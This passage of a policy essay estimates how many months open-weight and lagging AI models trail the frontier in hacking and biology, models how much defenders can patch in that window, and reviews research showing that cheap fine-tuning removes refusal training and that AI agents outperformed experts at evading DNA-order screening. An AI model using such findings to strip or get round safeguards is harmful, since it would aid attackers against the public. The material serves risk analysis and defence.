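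On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the top American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven. If that rate held, someone who could retry freely would succeed about once in every ten runs, though in a real network the failed runs might alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary because they could run only some of their tests on the model as Moonshot hosted it.

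GLM-5.3, released in August, came closer. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with capabilities similar to those of Mythos Preview had "now arrived", citing GLM-5.3 because it too can build a complete exploit on its own. But it scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview when Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined many cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a score of 160 in October's *The Epoch Brief*, against 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview about six months after Anthropic announced it, but the best one was close. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of five points may not mean much. The best closed models had meanwhile reached 171.

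### Why the estimates differ

Other researchers have calculated lags with different tests and rules. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's cyber scores. Lyptus Research, whose results appear in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, measured models by how long people take to do the hacking tasks the models could complete. For general ability, Epoch AI combined many benchmarks (standard tests) and compared the best open-weight model with earlier frontier models for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Raschka used a combined index from Artificial Analysis and counted from the day each model's weights became public.

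| Source | What the tests cover | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | Combined cyber score, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of hacking tasks | Open models | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | 4 months |
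| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (best Chinese) | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 177 days |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure the lag at different times. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind the frontier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had replaced it. Barry's figure also includes time after GLM-5.3's release. Frontier models first beat that model's score in April, and it was about two months old in October, so it was about four months behind when it was released. That agrees with AISI's result for narrow tasks.

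The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Epoch AI recalculated its scores many times from random samples of the test results, to see how much chance might have affected them. It counted an open-weight model as level with a frontier model if the open one scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations. This generous rule gave an average lag of four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The average gap in ability also suggests a longer lag. It was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

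The estimated gap may depend most on which tests are used. Developers can train their models towards benchmarks whose questions are public, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. A comparison across 17 benchmarks put open models roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests. Some of that difference may be measurement error. People who run private tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own service to keep their questions secret, and the outside companies they use instead sometimes run the model badly. But an attacker's target is unlikely to resemble a public benchmark, so the private-test figure may be a better guide to what a model can do in practice.

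Tests of the same model in the same field can also give different results. When GLM-5.2 came out, the security firms Graphistry and Semgrep each found it on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI, however, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models at cyber work.

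These differences make it hard to say whether lags are shrinking. AISI found a shorter lag in cyber ability than in 2025, while Epoch AI found a slightly longer lag in general ability than its three-month average for January 2023 to October 2025. For the most dangerous cyber skills, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag at release. A lag of that length means a larger gap in capability when the frontier moves faster.

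### What the estimates leave out

All these figures count from the date a leader released or announced a model, but leaders have their models before then. Epoch AI adds that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Laggards are therefore further behind what leaders can do in private than the estimates suggest. The larger gap doesn't necessarily give society more time to prepare, because people can't prepare for an ability they don't know about. Only the company and those it tells can use the months before an announcement.

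A single figure for a developer also hides differences between skills. GLM-5.2 lagged less in cyber work than overall, but Kimi K3 may have lagged more, since it did badly on the exploit tests even though Raschka puts it 95 days behind overall at its release. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Sometimes the developer creates the difference on purpose. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The model's three-month lag in general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it can hack.

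Evidence on biology is scarce. AISI tested only cyber ability and warned that its results do not carry over to other fields. According to The Next Web, SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on both cyber and biology tasks and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on each. One test of one model gives some reason to think that the lag in biology is also short, but it can't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

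Most estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they leave out lagging developers that sell closed models. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of the lag for two of these developers. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored 155.1, about the same as Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier and scored 155.3. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 147.4, about the same as OpenAI's o3, which was released that April and scored 147.3. The margins of error are several points wide, so neither lag is precise. But if Grok 4 was about level with the best models of its day, nobody had much experience with models that capable when xAI released it without a system card.

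This omission may become more serious. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, observes that Chinese developers seem to be moving towards keeping their best models closed. If they do, the best open-weight model would no longer show how far behind the best Chinese developer is.

### Why the lags are short

Lags are shorter than computing power alone would suggest. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. But Chinese developers need much less computing power to reach a given level. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of its more speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Its training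 also used fewer than the 10^25 operations at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

Followers can read published research and learn from the leaders' products which abilities are achievable. They can also copy those abilities through distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of prompts and training their own model on the answers. If the prompts ask for difficult programming work, the answers may include the stronger model's plans, code and corrections of its own mistakes. This gives a follower many examples of good work without having to find out how to train a model to produce them from scratch.

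A developer that trains its model on another model's answers can gain capabilities without the original safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account bans operate outside the model, so this training can't reproduce them. Refusal of harmful requests could carry over, but only if the developer includes refusals in the training data, and it can easily leave them out. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Such a result could come from distillation without further safety training or from independent training that neglected safety, so weak refusals are not evidence of copying.

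A developer also can't copy a model through distillation until it can obtain that model's answers, directly or through someone else. By restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic therefore made the model harder to copy as well as to misuse.

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of large-scale "distillation attacks" that illicitly extract American companies' innovations. In June, Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8". Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.2, did not respond when Axios asked for comment. The suggestion is hard for outsiders to assess. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for less than eight weeks when GLM-5.2 came out. That might have been enough time to improve a nearly finished model with GPT-5.5's answers, but it left little time to build a model around them.

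There is dispute over how much of the short lag distillation explains. Anthropic attributes the lag to Chinese developers' talent, their use of loopholes in American controls on chip exports, and distillation. It argues that if the United States and its allies dealt with the last two, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If so, most of the present closeness depends on things the United States could stop. Anthropic sells competing models and campaigns for these policies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But some of its evidence comes from the Chinese side. It reports that executives at leading Chinese developers name the shortage of chips as a chief constraint, and that one called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge".

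Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results, that the company is very good at its work. Z.ai was founded in 2019, and the first GLM model came out of Tsinghua University in March 2021, so the company has worked on its line of models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. Amazon's Ergo is also evidence that chips don't explain everything. Export controls don't restrict Amazon, but Ergo was about six months behind in December, twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot may be more skilled at building models, or it may have gained more from distillation, and the lags alone can't show which.

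How much control leaders have over the lag depends on why laggards are so close. If the main reason is distillation, leaders could lengthen the lag by blocking bulk copying or restricting their strongest models, and laggards would find it hard to overtake the models they copy. If the main reason is laggards' own skill, those measures would gain little time, and a careless developer might one day reach a dangerous capability first.

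## What defenders can do before the capability spreads

A lag of four to seven months helps only if people prepare during it. They can, and this is the most hopeful part of the argument about laggards. Frontier models show what attackers will soon be able to do, so defenders have some months to act on the warning, often with better models than the attackers will have.

### Why dangerous capabilities usually appear at the frontier first

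Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of performance. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of this trend. The access effect is that more developers can afford a model of any given quality. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money.

If a dangerous ability requires a certain level of performance, the developer with the largest budget reaches that level first. As efficiency improves, a developer with a moderate budget can eventually afford the ability too, but by then the same improvements have taken the biggest spender well beyond it. Costs can fall quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two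 years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

Defenders benefit because a developer with a large budget discovers the danger while few others can reproduce it. By the time others can, defenders may have something stronger to use against them. But this pattern assumes that developers differ mainly in budget, and an unusually skilled developer behind the frontier could break it.

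### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner offers early preparation by defenders as an alternative to keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands for good. To watch the frontier, a government needs to track only the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But an ability that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government trying to keep terrorists from ever getting a particular ability, such as help with hacking the power grid, therefore has to control more people every year as the ability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world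 in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a big enough plot of land came under scrutiny.

Companies and governments can lengthen the buffer by holding back open release, which delays the spread of the capability, or by forecasting it well enough to start preparing sooner, perhaps before any model has it. But the buffer can end without a new release if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Toner doubts that the strategy would be enough if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years. The strategy also applies only to misuse, a familiar problem with dangerous tools, and not to the risks of machines more capable than people, with which we have no experience.

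Bernardi and colleagues set out what people could do before a capability spreads. They describe harm from AI as a chain of events: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Safeguards and limits on release act early in the chain. Adaptation acts later and doesn't change which capabilities exist or who has them. People can avoid a harmful use by making it harder or more expensive, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the damage.

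One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Better intrusion detection and agreements between countries to bring attackers to justice help avoid such attacks. AI-assisted defence and networks for sharing information make an attack more likely to fail. Backup systems and plans for rapid repair limit the damage if it succeeds.

These measures work whichever developer's model the attacker uses. A water company that has repaired its software is safer whether the attacker has a careless laggard's model or has jailbroken a leader's. Preparation can therefore make a laggard's lapse matter less, even when the laggard has published model weights that nobody can withdraw.

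### How much a few months can achieve

The value of the buffer depends on how fast defenders work compared with how fast the capability spreads. Suppose they close half of the remaining weaknesses every h months. After a lag of L months,

share still open = 2^(−L/h)

| Time to close half the remaining weaknesses | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 40% | 16% |
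| 24 months | 89% | 79% |

The numbers are invented, but three months is a plausible half-life for software that its maker can update over the internet, and two years is plausible for a country's capacity to produce vaccines.

In the earlier example of 100 would-be attackers, the added risk became small when defenders cut every attacker's chance of success by nine-tenths. Closing nine-tenths of the weaknesses takes about 3.3 half-lives. That is about ten months if the half-life is three months, which is longer than the likely lag in cyber skills, and more than six and a half years if the half-life is two years.

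The formula is also generous to defenders, because it assumes that they start on the first day and eventually fix everything. If they start d months late and never fix a share f of the weaknesses, then

share still open = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−(L − d)/h)

If the number of unfixed weaknesses halves every three months, a four-month lag leaves about 40 per cent open. That rises to about 55 per cent if fixing starts after a one-month delay and 9 per cent of weaknesses are never fixed. Risk may fall more slowly than the number of weaknesses, since an attacker needs only one way in.

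### The head start with Claude Mythos Preview

Cyber defence offers a real test because a leading AI developer deliberately gave defenders a head start. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with organisations whose software much of the world depends on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They could use Claude Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, to look for flaws in software.

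Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

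In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in industries such as power, water and health care. The company expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months. Two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview in cyber ability. The head start over a broadly similar model was therefore closer to four months than a year.

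Fixing flaws went more slowly than finding them. Companies that repair their own code can move fast. In three weeks, businesses using an Anthropic scanning tool with a publicly available model patched more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source software is harder to patch because volunteers often maintain it. Someone has to confirm that the model's finding is real and write a report, and then a maintainer has to find time to write a fix. Anthropic reported that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, yet by 22 May maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs it had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down.

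Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws of every severity that its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) posted the first figures to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the figures on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
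| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

These counts allow a rough estimate of the half-life. Even on the most favourable assumption, that all 629 patches went to the 1,596 flaws maintainers already knew about in May, 61 per cent of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. That implies a half-life of about seven and a half months. At that rate, 69 per cent of flaws would still be open after a four-month lag. The half-life for flaws that matter may be shorter, because Anthropic probably misses some patches, and some reports are false alarms or concern bugs that maintainers see no need to fix.

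The delay begins before a report reaches a maintainer. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (October 2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand. A better model would lengthen this queue unless it could also do the checking. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches as well as find flaws, which may eventually ease the problem.

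Critics doubt that the project has achieved much. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes by November, only 15 more than in early September. Anthropic counts 629. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German-language analysis, explains most of the difference. VulnCheck counts flaws that the project's public ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure includes repairs that partners such as Microsoft make quietly to their own products. The head start may have helped most with those repairs, but outsiders can't measure how much.

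VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also questions the value of the findings. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as low-severity flaws, with nine still to assess. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic. That could mean most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time. More worryingly, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. The flaws behind these duplicates had been fixed or reported by someone else, but an attacker who found one would have kept it secret.

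### How long organisations take to install fixes

A patch protects only those who install it. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records that the security company Qualys collected on flaws that attackers were already exploiting. In 2025, organisations had still not dealt with 35 per cent of cases 28 days after CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its public list, compared with 27 per cent the year before. About 9 per cent of cases, or roughly 47 million, stayed open in the long run.

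If 9 per cent of cases never close, those figures fit a half-life of about 15 days for the rest. So four months is plenty of time for most organisations to install an urgent fix, and more time does little for those that never will. Organisations have less reason to hurry when attackers have not yet exploited a flaw, and probably take longer to fix it.

Defenders may not sustain this pace as models find more flaws. Organisations still took a median of nine days to close a case after detecting it, but the number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells automated tools for this work, so it has an interest in showing that human effort can't keep up. Still, its figures suggest that a surge of newly discovered flaws could lengthen the half-life when defenders most need to act quickly.

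Restricting access to a model also limits what defenders can do, because it keeps the model from most of them as well as from attackers. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the most advanced cyber tools, but by June it had admitted only about 200 to Glasswing. A hospital without access still benefits when the company that makes its software fixes a flaw, but it can't use the model to examine its own network.

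### Why biology may favour attackers

Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than protecting computers from a known flaw. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, Amodei argues that this is because a pathogen spreads by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people. In Anthropic's July statement on open weights, he cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow defence is even in the best case.

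For vaccines, then, a half-life of two years may not be too pessimistic, and a lag of a few months would achieve almost nothing. Other defences could be quicker. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, watching for outbreaks and screening orders for synthetic DNA. None of these requires a scientific breakthrough, and masks work even when nobody has identified the virus. Screening acts earlier, by keeping an attacker from getting the material, but it needs updating as models improve. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes tests in which AI agents did better than the median human expert at evading screening.

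Even quick measures help only if someone puts them in place. When OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025, it warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Toner took this as a sign that the buffer for that capability had already begun. In June 2026, about 16 months later, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft AI were still urging Congress to add safeguards against biological weapons (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Most estimates put developers behind the frontier less than half that time behind.

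### Whether models help novices in the laboratory

Some people worry less about biological attacks because they think the attacks are too hard to carry out. A model can write instructions, but someone still has to keep cells alive, handle tiny amounts of liquid and work out why an experiment failed. Biologists call this practical know-how tacit knowledge. If novices fail without it, whatever a model tells them, then a careless developer behind the frontier adds little biological risk, even while society's defences are weak.

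The best evidence for this view is the laboratory trial with 153 participants. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) gave people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks' access to a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants received goals but no instructions, and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a kind used in gene therapy.

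Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Those with models made somewhat more progress. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

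So few people finished the core tasks that the trial can't rule out a large effect on completion. Its result is consistent with models more than doubling the completion rate or cutting it by three-quarters. But the trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials without arousing suspicion.

A later analysis of the participants' conversations with the models weakens the case for relying on tacit knowledge. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA or the wrong method of joining them. Models from 2026 advised more accurately. Some of the novices' trouble therefore came from the quality of the advice, which, unlike the novices' manual skill, improves with each generation of models.

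Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, also argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the practical obstacle was never as high as people assume. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills. This is expert judgement, and the trial gives some reason for caution about it, since most participants failed at a sequence of routine techniques. But those participants were beginners, and the argument is more persuasive when applied to someone who has already spent a year or two in a laboratory.

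Models help more with work done entirely on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on biosecurity tasks than novices with only the internet.

Laggards have begun to run such tests themselves. Before releasing its Beam model, the AI company Reflection compared how much Beam and Kimi K3 helped a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Kimi K3 was already available, so the test measured the marginal risk of releasing Beam. It was too small to give a statistically significant result, covered only one pathogen and assessed only written plans. Reflection says its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage.

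None of these studies measured what novices could do in a laboratory with a model from late 2026. If lagging developers are about as far behind the frontier in biology as in cyber work, the best of them have already passed the frontier level of mid-2025, and the trial's results no longer apply to the models they release.

### What an early or untested release costs

A developer behind the frontier shortens the time defenders have to prepare when it makes a capability freely available sooner than anyone else would have. Suppose it releases a model without safeguards four months after the frontier model, and the next such model would have arrived three months later. If defenders fix half of the remaining weaknesses every three months from the frontier release, attackers get help when about 40 per cent of the weaknesses are still open, instead of about 20 per cent.

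With a half-life of two years, the same three months would have reduced the open share only from 89 to 82 per cent. Releasing early disrupts defenders' preparations less in this case, because they had barely begun. But slow defence doesn't make it safer for a laggard to leave out safeguards, because the lag has hardly reduced the danger and nearly all the protection comes from those safeguards.

Short delays also give defenders time to fix some weaknesses. In the two-week delay that Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3's weights, defenders could fix about a tenth of the remaining weaknesses if the half-life is three months, about 4 per cent if it is the seven and a half months estimated for open-source flaws, and about 1 per cent if it is two years. Z.ai's public warning may have helped defenders more than the delay, because they learned from it that the time they had based their plans on was nearly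 over.

A developer that skips testing can't give that warning. Its model may make a dangerous skill available to everyone while defenders still believe they have months left, and they will find out only when outsiders test the model or attackers use it. AISI published its cyber results for GLM-5.2 in the month after the model's release, which is fast for a careful study, but anyone could download the model in the meantime. If an untested model is the best in the world at some dangerous skill, defenders will have had no time to prepare for it.

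## Open weights and the removal of safeguards by fine-tuning

A company that sells access to a closed model can still change the model, add a filter or shut the service down if its testing was too weak or a safeguard fails. A developer that publishes weights gives up nearly all of these options at release. Whether skipping a precaution matters therefore depends on whether the precaution would have kept working after the weights were public.

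### Which precautions survive publication

| Precaution | Closed model | Model with public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The company can see every request | Nobody watches a copy on private hardware |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | The company runs them outside the model | Whoever runs the model can switch them off |
| Account bans | The company can cut off an abusive customer | Users need no account |
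| Refusal training | Works until someone finds a jailbreak | Works until someone removes it |
| Repair of new weaknesses | The company updates the version it serves | The developer can publish a better version, but the old one stays in circulation |
| Withdrawal | The company can stop offering the model | Existing copies keep working |
| Testing before release | Useful | Useful, if it covers altered versions of the model |
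| Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training | Useful | Useful, and hard to reverse |

A developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, and outsiders then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

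The precautions for closed models can fail too. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026, but a ban comes only after the company notices the abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also describes a criminal group that worked for about three weeks through a key it had stolen from a legitimate customer. Anthropic could at least end that access once it knew about the abuse.

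Developers of open-weight models sometimes rely on licences to restrict how the models are used. The licence for Meta's models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used them anyway. Companies that host open-weight models can monitor and filter their customers' use, which protects against misuse by people who lack the hardware to run the models themselves. A developer can also offer a model as a closed service for a while and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. After publication, it can no longer control who uses the model or how.

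### Why further training removes refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. The developer then trains it much more briefly to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This later training mainly changes which answers the model gives and leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, so a little more training can make the model answer the requests it was trained to refuse. Because the model has to learn hardly anything new to do this, its other abilities can remain largely intact.

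Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists the early studies. One showed that people could cheaply remove the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Another found that fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards even when the user did not intend it to.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) have since tested the problem more systematically. They altered 21 open-weight models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, in up to nine ways, some malicious and some benign. They scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They considered only alterations that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by no more than a tenth.

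Each of the 21 models had at least one such alteration that raised its harmfulness score above 0.74. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with no special defences, the highest scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning for harmless purposes also raised the scores, but by less. A business that adapts a model for its customers may therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

These results are more worrying because the limit on lost ability excludes models that comply with harmful requests but have become useless. Without the limit, the most compliant version of one model scored 18 per cent on the knowledge test, down from 59 per cent. A careful attacker could avoid such a loss, though a clumsy one might not.

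The models in this study were small, and the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger. Early results for mid-sized models show no sign that larger size protects the safeguards. After the same treatment, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. Altering a model on the scale of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, takes far more hardware, but one capable team can do it and share the altered model with everyone.

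Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone standard safety training within dozens of steps, where a step is one update of the model's weights. They say that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. That estimate is probably more accurate for small models than for the largest ones. Still, removing refusals costs a tiny fraction of the price of building the model.

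### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the ability to build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, the researchers trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. They also trained versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

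Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on tests of general ability. On a set of long questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered one beat the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. A developer that tested only the ordinary model would have badly misjudged what it was about to publish. Even the altered model, however, did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

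Extra training did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability. The ordinary model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and it failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily. No model in the study, including OpenAI's closed model o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

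OpenAI then considered how much the release would add to the help attackers could already get. In its own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" category in biology or cyber. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release would add only a small risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

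The comparison with other open-weight models supports this decision better than the comparison with o3. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, as an upper limit on what a jailbreaker could get. The public had only the guarded version, and most people could not get that much help from it. The comparison should reflect the help people can actually obtain, as in the example of 100 would-be attackers. Rival open-weight models are the fairer baseline because they had no enforceable safeguards. OpenAI did not give them the same extra training as gpt-oss, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

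Outside review was limited. METR (2025) examined OpenAI's method but did not assess whether the company should publish the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel objected that OpenAI had made its decision without external oversight and had judged the model against a baseline that keeps changing. The second objection is more serious because the baseline consisted of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, none of which had come with a comparable test. A careful developer was therefore measuring its release against what less careful developers had already released. Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger themselves and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well.

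### What has changed since August 2025

Other developers did not follow OpenAI's example. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations, and hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed were soon circulating. A year later, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

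The models have become much better at hacking. In 2025, every model OpenAI tested failed on its simulated networks. In 2026, Kimi K3 once completed a whole attack of this kind, and GLM-5.3 could build a working exploit on its own. OpenAI found that extra training could not make a model good at hacking if it was poor at it to begin with, but that is no reassurance about a model that is already good. The danger now also extends beyond hacking. In September 2026, Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence work and weapons development, and found that they were behind the frontier but often performed at worrying levels.

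OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss rested on two findings, that the model added little to what was already available and that it was not very dangerous in absolute terms. A developer releasing a near-copy of GLM-5.3 today could repeat the first claim but not the second, so the same reasoning now supports a release less strongly.

According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot took a different approach in October by removing cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training text and from the practice tasks used in later training, while keeping the model's general programming skills. The company said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a cautious step, but the standard is still relative, so a dangerous model just short of the frontier would meet it.

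Chinese developers may soon have legal reasons for caution as well. A week before Moonshot's announcement, the government proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malicious software and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment. Its effect would depend on whether officials treat publishing weights as an export.

### Removing knowledge instead of training refusals

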